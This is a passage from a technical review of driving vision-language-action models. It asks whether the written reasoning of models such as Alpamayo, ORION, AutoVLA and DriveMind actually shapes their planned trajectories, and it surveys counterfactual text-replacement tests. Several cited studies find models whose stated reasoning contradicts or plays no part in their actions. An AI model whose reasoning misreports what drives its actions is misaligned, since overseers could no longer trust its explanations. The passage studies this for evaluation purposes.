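The only visible advantage of reasoning is a lower collision rate, 2.15% compared with 2.55% without it. If these are shares of the 2,800 test scenes, they amount to about 60 and 71 collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

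The large drop without priors has more than one possible explanation. Pictures taken at a single moment don't show a car's speed, so even a perfect reasoner would have trouble predicting how far the car will travel in three seconds. Without a route target, the reasoner may not know which way to turn either. In lane changes the open-loop score fell from 92.33 to 27.48, while for cars standing in traffic it fell only from 99.29 to 94.47. Song and colleagues take the larger drop in hard scenes as a sign that the model relies on shortcuts when driving gets difficult, but it could equally reflect how much more there is to guess when the car is changing lanes.

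Song and colleagues trained a model with images and reasoning but no priors, and did not train one with images alone for comparison. The published results therefore can't rule out that reasoning helps when the priors are removed.

### Changing the inputs of one trained model

The results in the table, like the Alpamayo-R1 results with and without reasoning, come from separately trained models, so they don't show what any one model does with the reasoning it writes. Song and colleagues therefore also changed the inputs and text of models they had already trained.

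The most direct test replaced the driving decision at the end of the complete model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The model then produced its trajectory with the images unchanged, and its open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene gave 92.36.

These numbers suggest that the decision had little effect, but the scoring is too coarse to confirm this. nuPlan's open-loop score is based on error thresholds. Over a three-second horizon, a plan counts as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the human path, and a scene fails for misses only if they occur in more than 30% of its moments. The average and final errors each have a limit of 8 metres.

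Suppose a human driver holds a steady speed for one second and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared for a red light. A plan that ignores the light ends up too far forward by

$$\tfrac12\times2.5\times2^2=5\text{ metres}$$

after three seconds. It would still get full marks. A swapped decision could thus have moved many trajectories by several metres without changing the score. Measuring the distance between the plans before and after the swap would have settled the matter. The rest of the reasoning also stayed in place, including its description of lanes, lights and nearby vehicles, so the test doesn't cover the text as a whole.

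#### Where the model's attention went

Song and colleagues next looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the earlier input contributes when the model generates the next word or number. They added up the weights on each kind of input while the model wrote its trajectory. The model in this test had also gone through RL.

| Attention while planning | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
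|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Priors | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Reasoning text | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

They conclude that the model plans almost exclusively from the priors. Their figures don't fit that claim well, since the reasoning text received more attention than the priors in two of the three layers and 19% in the last. The low figure for images is also ambiguous, because a model that learned about the scene by reading its own description would pay little attention to the images while planning. Attention weights don't measure how much the output would change, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

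#### False speeds and mirrored histories

The most revealing tests left the images alone and falsified the priors. In the first, Song and colleagues added a small sideways component to the car's speed, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of its current speed $v$. They then measured how far the end of the planned path moved, and divided this by the distance that the false sideways speed would cover in the planning time $T$:

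$$\mathrm{RID}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert p_i-\tilde p_i\rVert}{\delta\,v_i\,T}$$

Here $p_i$ and $\tilde p_i$ are the endpoints before and after the change. At 10 metres per second, with $\delta=0.1$, the false speed would carry the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. In this case, a ratio of 1 means that the endpoint moved 3 metres.

| False sideways speed | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 30% |
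|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift of endpoint | 0.55 m | 2.17 m | 3.75 m | 5.89 m | 15.46 m |
| Ratio (RID) | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.04 | 2.17 | 2.04 |

The model overreacted to every change except the smallest. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that wasn't specially trained for this task, had a ratio of 1.35 at 10%. But a model that responds strongly to priors may also respond to text.

The second test is more relevant to agreement. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too. They inspected the RL-trained model's outputs by hand and found a contradiction between the text and the trajectory in every tested case. For example, the text still gave correct reasons for going left while the trajectory went right.

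This is strong evidence that a common cause produced much of the usual agreement between the model's text and its trajectory. In an ordinary recording, the images and the past path come from the same drive. The model can describe the manoeuvre from the images and continue it from the past path, so the text and trajectory will match. Mirroring the past path breaks that link, and the trajectory then follows the mirrored path. The text may still have some influence when the past path is less decisive.

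### Reinforcement learning on top

Song and colleagues wondered whether reinforcement learning could make the reasoning matter. They used GRPO, which in this case generated eight outputs for each scene and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and use of the required format.

RL did not improve the open-loop score of the model that already imitated written reasoning, which went from 92.56 to 92.25. RL raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 31.50 to 77.84, but a version trained by RL without priors reached only 27.84. That version was worse than the untrained model on open-loop score and collision rate, but it had a smaller average error (5.39 against 7.02 metres) and a higher closed-loop score (55.44 against 36.99). Song and colleagues' description of a collapse to well below the untrained model therefore fits only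 the first two measures.

They then added a reward for mentioning important objects such as traffic lights, signs and nearby pedestrians. The models learned to mention over 70% of these objects on average, but their plans did not become more robust. With a false sideways speed of 10%, the planned endpoint of the model that had first learned from written reasoning still moved by 5.77 metres, about as much as before.

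None of these rewards depended on whether the trajectory followed the text. If the model can already produce an accurate path by continuing the past motion, a reward for accuracy will reinforce that behavior. The experiment therefore shows the limits of rewarding good paths and good descriptions separately, but not what would happen if the model were rewarded for making the path follow the description.

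### How far the decoupling hypothesis reaches

Song and colleagues call their explanation the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They propose that planning relies mainly on textual priors as shortcuts and largely ignores the images and the reasoning. They describe the reasoning as "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" and consider this a fundamental problem with how developers currently train vision-language driving models.

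The evidence that priors dominate in their own models is good. The wider claim is less secure, partly because the horizon is only three seconds. A car's momentum largely determines where it will be in one second and is still a good guide to where it will be in three. Reasons such as a closed lane or a coming exit matter more over longer periods. The closed-loop tests have the same weakness, and the other vehicles in them followed their recorded paths regardless of what the model did.

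*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, found that reasoning had a clear benefit over six seconds, even though its models also received the car's speed and past path. The models reason in two to six fixed labels, such as "decelerate" or "prepare for a left turn", instead of sentences. The table gives errors along the road and sideways separately, in metres.

| | Along the road, all scenes (ADE) | Sideways, all scenes (ADE) | Sideways at 6 s, lane changes (FDE) |
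|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 1.645 | 0.261 | 1.616 |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 1.438 | 0.280 | 0.769 |
| Short action labels | 1.323 | 0.216 | 0.648 |

Written reasoning more than halved the final sideways error in lane changes, where past motion is a poor guide to future motion, but it slightly increased sideways error across all scenes.

These are open-loop results from separately trained models, so they have the same limitation as DriveMind's main table. *XCoT-VLA* also reports that when XPeng added the action labels through joint training, the error along the road in the first two seconds rose from 0.277 to 1.168 metres. The error stayed at 0.277 when XPeng trained separate parts of the network for reasoning and control. The training method changed the result far more than the presence of reasoning did, so a gap between two trained models, or the absence of one, can come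 from side effects of training.

Tests on fixed models avoid this problem, and some contradict the hypothesis as a general rule. *GridDriver* (2026) edited the text that a driving model writes before planning, while keeping the model and nuScenes images the same. The edits steered the three-second plan. The effects were similar in versions with and without explicit information about the car's own motion, so access to priors doesn't necessarily make the text irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text.

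Song and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 50,000 examples, while XPeng used 3.6 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger trained models remain to be explored. Their hypothesis is best read as describing what can happen when priors nearly determine the answer, and any claim about another model needs a test of that model.

### Answering questions without seeing the road

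Some benchmarks ask questions about the scene and grade the model's answers instead of its trajectory. Xie, Kong and colleagues found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (ICCV 2025) that a high score often doesn't show even that the answers are based on the images.

Xie and colleagues examined DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes, and DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on it. When they removed all visual information, the model answered over 90% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly. These questions ask how a particular object is moving. The answer is usually "going ahead", and the model had learned to give this most common answer.

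Questions about the car's own behaviour have the same problem, since "going straight" is correct in about 78.6% of them. Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, another dataset of driving explanations, where most actions are stopping or going ahead.

Xie and colleagues found the same problem when they tested 12 vision-language models. The models often did about as well from the question alone as with clear images. Some wrote plausible descriptions of scenes they had never been shown, and automatic graders accepted the descriptions. To partly address this, Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from 200 moments with a more even mix of answers, and gave the graders more context about each scene.

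*DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 models chose a manoeuvre with and without the correct answers to earlier questions about the scene. On average, the models chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with all the earlier answers and 82.7% without them. Hao and colleagues attribute part of this drop to removing vision, but they appear to have removed only the written answers about visual details and kept the images.

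The 8-point difference shows that these models can use correct text, but also that they can choose most manoeuvres without it. Because the helpful text came from the benchmark, the result gives little evidence about whether a model would use reasoning it had written itself.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests both a model's answers to questions and its trajectories. This measures more of the model's abilities than either test alone, but good answers and good driving could still be linked only by a common cause.

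### Labels written in hindsight

Like NVIDIA with Alpamayo-R1, Song and colleagues produced most of their reasoning texts in hindsight. They gave GPT-4.1 the images, exact data about the scene and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain that path. They told it to write as if it were predicting, and forbade phrases such as "according to the future".

Human reviewers then checked about 5,000 examples and sent back only two. One of their criteria was that the reasoning should be consistent with the recorded trajectory. The low rejection rate suggests that the descriptions are good. It also means that the text agrees with the trajectory in practically every training example.

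*XCoT-VLA* uses a similar procedure. XPeng's software first identifies the manoeuvre from a recording that extends six seconds into the future. Several vision-language models then generate reasons for it, and the software selects the one they agree on most. Fixed rules turn the manoeuvre and the reason into the short action labels.

Neither procedure can recover what the driver was thinking. Suppose a driver slows down to look for a house number while a pedestrian is standing near the kerb. An explanation written afterwards will probably mention the pedestrian, and several models may agree on it. The explanation would match the action but give the wrong reason. For a similar reason, Hao and colleagues criticise action labels that people add after the drive, and take theirs from what drivers did at the time. Their labels record the action more faithfully, but still don't record the driver's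 reason for it.

As with Alpamayo-R1, a model can learn to reproduce such matching pairs without using the text if the images and priors are enough to predict the path.

Hindsight labels may even encourage a model to use its text. During training, XCoT-VLA's trajectory generator receives the correct action labels, which contain information about the future path that the images may lack. DriveMind's models also learn to write each trajectory after the correct reasoning. The benefit of reading the text depends on how much it adds to the other inputs. It may add almost nothing over three seconds when the past path is available, but it could add a lot over six seconds before a lane change. This would explain why the two studies reached such different results, though neither tested it.

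The same reasoning suggests that an agreement score would be most informative in cases such as a junction where half of the recorded drivers turned left and half turned right, with nothing in the images or priors to tell them apart. There, a model that chose its text and its trajectory separately would match only half the time. The same model would match by chance in about 90% of cases if 95% of drivers turned left, and every time if the input included a route command. A model that planned from its text would match every time in all three situations, so only the evenly split junction would clearly distinguish the two models.

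## How reasoning text can reach the action in different model designs

The generated text can affect the current plan only if the component that outputs the trajectory has at least one input that depends on that text. If the component also receives images or priors, it can form a plan without the text. Readers can usually work out these connections from the paper and the code before running any tests.

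*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* expresses this as two steps. The model first generates a reasoning text $c$ from the scene context $x$, which includes the images and the priors. It then generates a trajectory $a$ from both:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid c,x)$$

In the second step, $x$ can affect the action $a$ through the text $c$ or directly. The second step would be $p(a\mid c)$ in a pure causal chain and $p(a\mid x)$ if $x$ were purely a common cause of the text and the action.

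### AutoVLA: text and movements in one sequence

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generate them one at a time. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extended this to driving by adding 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of a small vision-language model. Each action token represents a change in position and heading over half a second, so ten tokens make a five-second path.

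The model writes its reasoning tokens $l_1,\dots,l_L$ and then its action tokens $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$. The probability of each action token is

$$p(a_t\mid l_1,\dots,l_L,\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\;C,I,S)$$

where $C$ is the camera images, $I$ the route instruction, and $S$ the car's speed, acceleration and past actions. Every word of the reasoning can therefore influence every movement, in the same way that earlier words in a sentence influence later ones.

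The formula also shows that the model could choose an action token without using the reasoning text, because it has access to the images, instruction, vehicle state and earlier action tokens. If the first action token is half a second of gentle braking, more gentle braking is a good guess for the second, regardless of the text.

AutoVLA can also skip the reasoning altogether. In some of its training examples, a short fixed phrase indicates that no reasoning is needed, and the action tokens follow immediately. Planning takes about 1 second in this mode and 10.5 seconds with full reasoning. Zhou and colleagues then used RL to discourage long texts, with the reward

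$$r=r_{\text{driving}}-\lambda\,r_{\text{length}}$$

Here $r_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty for long reasoning and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This reward doesn't depend on whether the path follows the text. After RL, the average running time fell by 66.8%, and the NAVSIM score rose from 80.5 to 89.1 out of 100. Most of the text the model had been writing in simple scenes was evidently unnecessary.

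A tester can replace any part of AutoVLA's reasoning, but the choice of part can affect the result. The training texts cover the scene, the important objects, the predicted behavior of other road users, and finally the choice of action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* changed the meaning of the last part, the stated reason for the action. If a model planned from its own scene description, this edit might not change its action, and its reasoning could seem to have no effect. The tester also has to have the model regenerate all its action tokens, because keeping the first few would carry over the old plan.

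### ORION: three answers and a planning token

The simplest way to connect reasoning and action would be to have the model write its path as ordinary text, coordinate by coordinate, but this produces poor driving. *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting a trajectory from the same language model with the same visual inputs. The version that wrote its path as text had a closed-loop driving score of 42.23, while the version with a separate trajectory generator scored 77.74. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction between written coordinates and action tokens.

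ORION's language model answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right action, in that order. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next round. In a fourth round, the language model processes everything so far and produces a single planning token $s$:

$$s\sim p(s\mid x_s,x_h,x_q,x_a)$$

The inputs are tokens for the current scene ($x_s$), the recent past ($x_h$), the questions ($x_q$) and the answers ($x_a$). The trajectory generator receives only $s$.

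This design forces the plan through the language model but not through the reasoning text, which is only one of the things that shape $s$. The planning token is a long list of numbers, and it can encode a pedestrian's position directly from $x_s$ even if no answer mentions a pedestrian.

ORION's training aligns its planning token with the recorded trajectory, although Fu and colleagues describe ORION as aligning its "reasoning space" with its "action space". One part of the training objective rewards good answers and another rewards good trajectories, but no part compares the answers with the trajectory. The planning token therefore learns to hold any information that predicts the path, regardless of its source.

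The route command can also affect the action without passing through the text. ORION plans six paths, one for each possible command, so the command can probably determine whether the car turns left or right regardless of what the answers recommend.

Fu and colleagues also trained a version without the auxiliary question-and-answer tasks. Its driving score was 74.10 instead of 77.74, and it completed 44.66% of its routes instead of 54.62%. Training on these tasks clearly helped, but comparing separately trained models doesn't show whether the planning token depends on the answers given during a drive.

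Researchers can replace any of the three answers before the planning round, and Nguyen and colleagues replaced all three. Changing only the scene description and letting the model rewrite the other two answers would be a different test, because the change could then reach the plan through the rewritten answers. Keeping those two answers fixed would prevent this.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* changed much less of ORION's text. The edits that changed its meaning targeted the justification after the recommended action, so the recommendation itself probably stayed in place. If the text still recommends slowing down and only the reason has changed, a planner that follows the recommendation should still plan the same path.

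### Alpamayo: a generator that uses the text's stored states

*Alpamayo-R1* arranges images, past motion, reasoning text and trajectory in one sequence, where each part depends on everything before it. A separate network, the action expert, produces the final trajectory. It uses flow matching to refine random numbers over several steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. Equations of motion then convert these pairs into positions.

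The action expert attends to the language model's KV cache and the visual features, rather than receiving the words themselves. The cache holds two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, that the language model stores at each layer for each token it processes. The key helps determine how strongly later steps attend to the token, and the value is what the token contributes to those steps.

The text can therefore influence the trajectory at every refinement step, but the action expert can also give it very little weight and rely mainly on the visual features and past motion.

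Even the stored states for the text can contain visual information, because the language model has access to the images while it processes each word. For example, the state for "clear" in "the road is clear" can contain some information about a pedestrian in the picture. An action expert that attended only to the text's states would therefore still receive some visual information.

To replace the reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues put the new words through the language model one at a time and rebuilt the stored states, as if Alpamayo had written the new sentence itself. Editing only the sentence on the screen would not have affected the action, because the action expert would still have used the stored states of the old one.

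Alpamayo's reasoning is usually a single sentence, so a tester can replace all of it. One of Nguyen and colleagues' replacements was "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane." This sentence doesn't specify how hard to brake, where to stop or how the road curves. Even a planner that always followed its text would need the images and the car's speed to work out those details. Removing the direct route would therefore probably make the car drive worse.

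*XCoT-VLA* also keeps the direct route from observations to actions, even though XPeng designed its short action labels specifically to control the trajectory. Each of the model's 24 slots for future movements can attend to both the labels and the original observations, so the model can bypass the labels. The labels are still easier to replace cleanly than a paragraph of prose.

#### Which training the released Alpamayo models had

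*Alpamayo-R1* reports that RL post-training improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. However, the 10-billion-parameter model that outside researchers can download had only supervised fine-tuning, according to *Alpamayo 1*, NVIDIA's guide to the released weights. The release includes code for RL but no weights trained with it. NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 in January 2026.

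Later studies therefore correctly describe the released R1 as a model without RL, and the 37% improvement is not evidence about their results. NVIDIA also provides scripts for adding RL, so a study of "Alpamayo-R1" should specify which weights it used.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) confirms that Alpamayo 1.5 received RL post-training. The model also has a larger training set and a newer language model at its core, Cosmos-Reason2, although *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* presents the two models as differing only in post-training. A difference between them could therefore come from any of these changes, not only from RL.

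Alpamayo 1.5 can take route instructions, which the released R1 does not accept. At a junction, R1 therefore has one fewer input that could determine both its text and its path.

### OmniDrive: two outputs without a link

According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling*, OmniDrive's planning head, which outputs the trajectory, doesn't depend on the generated reasoning. Replacing the text would therefore leave the trajectory unchanged, as with Model A in the toy example.

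Fu and colleagues describe OmniDrive differently, as a model that writes its trajectory as text. If so, the trajectory could depend on any reasoning written before it, much as in AutoVLA. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the model. A tester needs to check the code that produces the trajectory, because a model's name is not enough to establish how its parts are connected.

Tang and colleagues warn in their survey that text may look like reasoning even if a separate planner or action head produced the action.

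*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* left out OmniDrive because there was no link to test. It also left out Impromptu VLA because that model fills in a fixed planning template, so its text has no scene-specific decision to reverse. It left out AutoDrive-R² because that model writes its coordinates within free text and has no separate statement of its decision that could be edited without disrupting the coordinates. AutoDrive-R²'s text may well influence its path, but this test can't measure that influence.

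These exclusions make sense, but they mean that all four models in the study had a route from text to action, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such a route is among driving models.

### Models that use language only in training

Some driving models learn from language during training but write no text while driving. *Alpamayo-R1* gives two examples. In VLM-AD, a vision-language model supervises the driving model during training, and DiMA transfers a language model's knowledge to a planner that runs without the language model. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* similarly recommends NVIDIA's latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, as an offline teacher whose outputs or internal features can train a smaller model for use in the car.

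Such a planner produces no reasoning text while the car drives, so there is none to score or replace. If an engineer asks the teacher to explain one of the smaller model's manoeuvres, the teacher generates a new explanation, which may be plausible or even correct but played no part in the manoeuvre.

Other designs replace the words with hidden tokens. OneVL, one of the models in Tang and colleagues' survey, has four for visual information and two for language. It scored 88.84 on NAVSIM in 4.46 seconds per plan, compared with 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version with written reasoning. Researchers could still alter the hidden tokens and see whether the path changes, but they would first have to work out what the tokens represent, which is much harder than reading a sentence.

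The table summarises the connections in each design.

| Design | Route through the text | Route around the text | Text that can be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Action tokens follow the text in one sequence | Images, instruction, vehicle state and earlier action tokens | Any part of the reasoning, if the model writes any |
| ORION | Answers feed the planning token | Scene and history tokens feed the planning token | Each of the three answers |
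| Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 | Action expert attends to the text's stored states | Action expert attends to visual features and past motion | The whole sentence, after rebuilding the stored states |
| XCoT-VLA | Movement slots attend to the action labels | Movement slots attend to the observations | Two to six labels |
| OmniDrive with a separate planning head | None | The whole plan | None that could affect the plan |
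| Language only in training | None while driving | The whole plan | None |

### Why a route does not prove influence

Changing the reasoning text can change the action only if the model's design gives the text a route to the action. Training then determines how much the model uses that route. A simplified planner shows why ordinary driving data may not determine how much the action depends on the text.

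Suppose that the image gives a signal $s$, which is 1 if the car should brake and 0 if it should continue. The text gives a similar signal $t$. The planner combines them into a braking command $b$, using a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$b=w\,t+(1-w)\,s$$

If text and image always agree in the training data, then $t=s$ and

$$b=w\,s+(1-w)\,s=s$$

When the two signals agree, the weight $w$ drops out of the command. A planner with $w=0$, which never uses its text, and one with $w=1$, which uses only its text, then fit the data equally well, and both get a perfect agreement score. Their commands differ only when the signals conflict. If the road is clear ($s=0$) but the text calls for braking ($t=1$), the command is $b=w$, so measuring the command gives the weight.

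In real models, the text and the images are both imperfect guides to the recorded path, so training usually favours whichever is more reliable or easier to use. Still, the example shows why a diagram with an arrow from text to action can't settle whether the text drives the action, no matter how many recordings of normal driving accompany it.

Fu and colleagues built a two-part system in which a language model gave commands such as "turn left" to VAD, the conventional planner from the nuScenes tests. The system's closed-loop results were very close to those published for VAD alone. Fu and colleagues suggest that VAD's limited driving ability held the system back. But VAD, which has its own view of the road, may also have made little use of the commands, and the driving scores are consistent with both explanations.

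Removing the images from the planner's input does not ensure that the plan depends on the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues mention early systems that translated sensor data into text and passed it to a language model for planning. In such a system, the planner receives information about the scene only as text. But if the language model also writes reasoning before it plans, it can still base the plan on the original scene description without using the reasoning.

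Besides its meaning, a text's length in tokens, its wording and its mere presence all affect the internal states that the trajectory generator receives. ORION's path, for example, changed when the text was replaced, but the change did not depend on what the text meant. A change in the path after an edit therefore shows that the text affects the path, but showing that the model uses the text's meaning requires further controls.

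## How to test reliance by replacing the reasoning text

A tester compares several edits to separate the effect of a text's meaning from the effects of its wording and length. If meaning matters, replacing "stop" with "continue" should change the plan more than replacing it with "come to a halt".

### Keeping everything else the same

The images, priors and random seed all have to stay the same for every edit. Alpamayo's action expert builds each trajectory from random numbers set by the seed, so two runs with identical text but different seeds could produce different plans.

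Next, the tester runs the own-text control by putting the model's original text back through the replacement procedure, which should change nothing. Nguyen and colleagues call this selfsplice. In their tests, Alpamayo's plans and stored states were identical afterwards. ORION's plans moved by less than 2 millimetres at three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor.

Other procedures have larger side effects. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) put a robot model's own reasoning text back at one moment and found that the next action changed by up to 0.024, when the largest translation component of that action was only 0.092. They did not measure whether this affected the robot's success. A tester whose procedure has side effects should send every text through it, including the original, so that the side effects are the same for all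 of them.

The own-text control can pass even when the replacement doesn't work. Suppose a programming error leaves the old stored states in place whatever text the tester enters. Putting the model's own text back would change nothing, so the control would pass. No other edit would change anything either, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its text. To rule this out, the tester should also confirm that a different text produces different stored states.

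### What each edit isolates

The paraphrase control follows the own-text control and measures sensitivity to wording. The remaining edits remove the text's content or change its meaning. The examples below could replace "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane".

| Edit | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Come to a halt, as a pedestrian is in the lane" | Wording |
| Deleted text | No text | Whether any text is present |
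| Filler | Dots with the same length in tokens | Loss of content at the same length |
| Shuffled words | "Lane the for in pedestrian stop the" | Grammar and word order |
| Repeated word | "Scene scene scene scene" | One word, and the number of repetitions |
| Rewritten decision | "Continue, as the pedestrian has left the lane" | A new decision, freely worded |
| Negated decision | "There is no need to stop; keep the current speed" | A reversed decision in a fixed template |
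| Decision from another scene | "Accelerate to follow the car ahead" | A different decision in text the model wrote itself |

A paraphrase has to preserve the strength of the instruction. If it turned "slow down" into "brake hard", part of its effect on the model's actions would come from the change in meaning.

Deleting the reasoning text and replacing it with filler work best as tests when used together. If deletion changes the plan much more than filler does, the model is probably reacting more to the missing tokens than to the missing content.

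Shuffling is harder to interpret when the text is short. The shuffled example still contains "stop" and "pedestrian", so a model that reacted to key words would probably still brake. Repeating a neutral word avoids this ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues repeated "depicts", a common word in ORION's scene descriptions, between 3 and 150 times per answer. Varying the number of repetitions also let them study the effect of length.

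The three edits that change the decision have different weaknesses. A free rewrite may change more than the decision. The negated example still contains the word "stop", which could mislead a model that responds to key words. A decision from another scene reads naturally but may mention a car that isn't there. If all three move the plan in the expected direction, none of these weaknesses is likely to fully explain the shift.

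Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used all three in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling*. One language model wrote the paraphrases and the rewritten decisions. A language model from a different family classified each decision by speed and direction. The researchers used these classifications to check that the rewritten and negated decisions differed from the originals, and to select suitable decisions from other scenes.

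### From metres to a percentage

For a scene $s$, let $a_{\text{self}}(s)$ be the plan made with the model's own text and $a_T(s)$ the plan made after edit $T$. Manalu and colleagues first measure the displacement between the two plans, where $\mathcal D$ is either ADE or FDE:

$$d_T(s)=\mathcal D\big(a_T(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

They then subtract the displacement caused by a paraphrase in the same scene with the same seed:

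$$\Delta_T(s)=d_T(s)-d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

To compare models, they average this difference over scenes and seeds and divide it by $C_{\text{cam}}$, the average displacement when they blank the cameras:

$$\text{relative effect}=\frac{\overline{\Delta_T}}{C_{\text{cam}}}$$

Suppose negating the decision moves a plan by 0.60 metres on average, a paraphrase moves it by 0.15 metres, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3.0 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is then $0.60-0.15=0.45$ metres, and the relative effect is $0.45/3.0=15\%$.

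The 0.45 metres is a cautious estimate because the formula gives the lower limit of the average distance between the negated and paraphrased plans. That distance could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75 metres, depending on whether the plans moved in similar or opposite directions. If the paraphrase moves a plan further than the negation does, the formula gives a negative result.

Dividing by the effect of blanking the cameras helps compare models that plan over different periods. A change in braking of $b$ metres per second squared moves the car's position by $\tfrac12bt^2$ after $t$ seconds, so the same change produces four times as much displacement after six seconds as after three.

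But the 15% only compares the effect of changing the text's meaning with the effect of blanking the cameras. It isn't the share of the action that the text determines. Blanking the cameras is an extreme intervention that the model may never have encountered in training, so it may respond erratically. The percentage also depends on how much the model uses its cameras. If a second model's plans also move by 0.45 metres after a change in meaning, but by only 0.9 metres with blank cameras, its relative effect is 50%. The text moves both models' plans by the same distance, but the second model may rely more on its speed and past positions than on the images.

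If the tester blanks the cameras before the model writes its reasoning text, the text may change too. The effect of blanking the cameras, which serves as the yardstick, would then partly reflect the text's influence. The tester can avoid this by keeping the original text when blanking the cameras.

The measured effect can also be compared with how far the plan would move if the model followed the new text. Suppose the text calls for gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared. Over three seconds, with a point every tenth of a second, following it would move the plan by about 1.6 metres on average, so a measured effect of 0.45 metres would be about 28% of that. This is easier to interpret than a comparison with blank cameras, but the tester has to decide how strongly a car should brake in response to "slow down".

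### Measuring direction as well as distance

ADE and FDE are never negative, so they can't show whether an edit made the car slower or faster. Suppose a plan covers 16 metres in two seconds. After the tester inserts "stop for the pedestrian", the new plan might cover 15.4 or 16.6 metres. The endpoint moves 0.6 metres in both cases, but only the shorter plan is consistent with the instruction.

Signed displacement keeps this information. It is $15.4-16=-0.6$ metres for the shorter plan and $16.6-16=+0.6$ metres for the longer one. For a turn, the tester can measure sideways displacement and give left and right opposite signs. Nguyen and colleagues measured signed forward displacement and found that some texts about stopping made ORION plan to drive further.

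Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also require a change in the intended direction before they call a correction to the reasoning "actionable". To test a stated intention to grasp something, they measure the gap between the robot's fingers. They count the intention as followed if the fingers close by more than 2 millimetres, contradicted if the fingers open by more than 2 millimetres, and unchanged otherwise.

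A signed average can hide large effects. If an edit lengthens half of the plans by 1 metre and shortens the other half by 1 metre, the signed average is zero and the unsigned average is 1 metre. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also report how many plans became shorter or longer by more than 0.1 metres. Random variation tends to cancel out in a signed average but always increases an unsigned one, which is another reason to subtract the effect of a paraphrase from unsigned displacement.

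### Testing single plans and whole drives

In an open-loop replacement test, the car keeps following its original plans. At each moment, the tester inserts the new text and records the resulting plan without having the car follow it. The two plans in each comparison therefore start from the same position and use the same images.

In a closed-loop test, the car follows the altered plans. This shows what the text can do to a real drive, but the images and priors stay the same only until the car's path changes. The effects also build up over time. If a text shortens a two-second plan by 0.4 metres, that corresponds to steady braking of 0.2 metres per second squared. Keeping this up for six seconds would leave the car

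$$\tfrac12\times0.2\times6^2=3.6\text{ metres}$$

behind. The real gap could be larger, because the car's reduced speed becomes one of the priors for its next plan.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give opposite results. One text about accelerating made ORION's open-loop plans longer but its closed-loop drives slightly slower. An open-loop test is better for establishing whether the text directly affects a plan, and a closed-loop test for measuring the practical consequences. Closed-loop tests also usually repeat the same text throughout the drive, so a sentence like "Stop for the pedestrian" makes less and less sense if no pedestrian appears.

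### Counting independent cases

A simulated drive produces many plans, but neighbouring plans are very similar. Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their tests with seven seeds and 38 moments per drive, for a total of 266 comparisons. If $n$ is the total number of comparisons, $m$ the number per drive and $\rho$ the correlation between comparisons from the same drive, a common estimate of the equivalent number of independent comparisons is

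$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between comparisons from the same drive, the 266 comparisons carry only about as much information as $266/19.5\approx14$ independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore average the effect within each drive and base their significance tests on the seven averages.

Even this supports only a narrow conclusion, since all seven drives used the same road. Running more seeds would measure how reliably the effect occurs on that road, but not whether it occurs on others. For a general claim about a model, the scene or task is a better unit of analysis. Trinh and colleagues ran 600 robot trials per condition but treated them as ten cases because there were only ten tasks. Manalu and colleagues used 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another, with three seeds each.

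Trinh and colleagues also chose their main statistical test and predicted its outcome before running the decisive condition. This is good practice for text replacement because there are many possible replacement texts. A tester who tries twenty and reports only the strongest effect will probably overestimate how much the model relies on its reasoning text.

### Choosing which part of the text to edit

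Changing only the stated decision can miss the influence of the scene description before it, as with AutoVLA. Replacing the whole text with a consistent alternative avoids this problem but doesn't show which part affected the plan. If the plan changes, the tester can find out by restoring the original parts one at a time.

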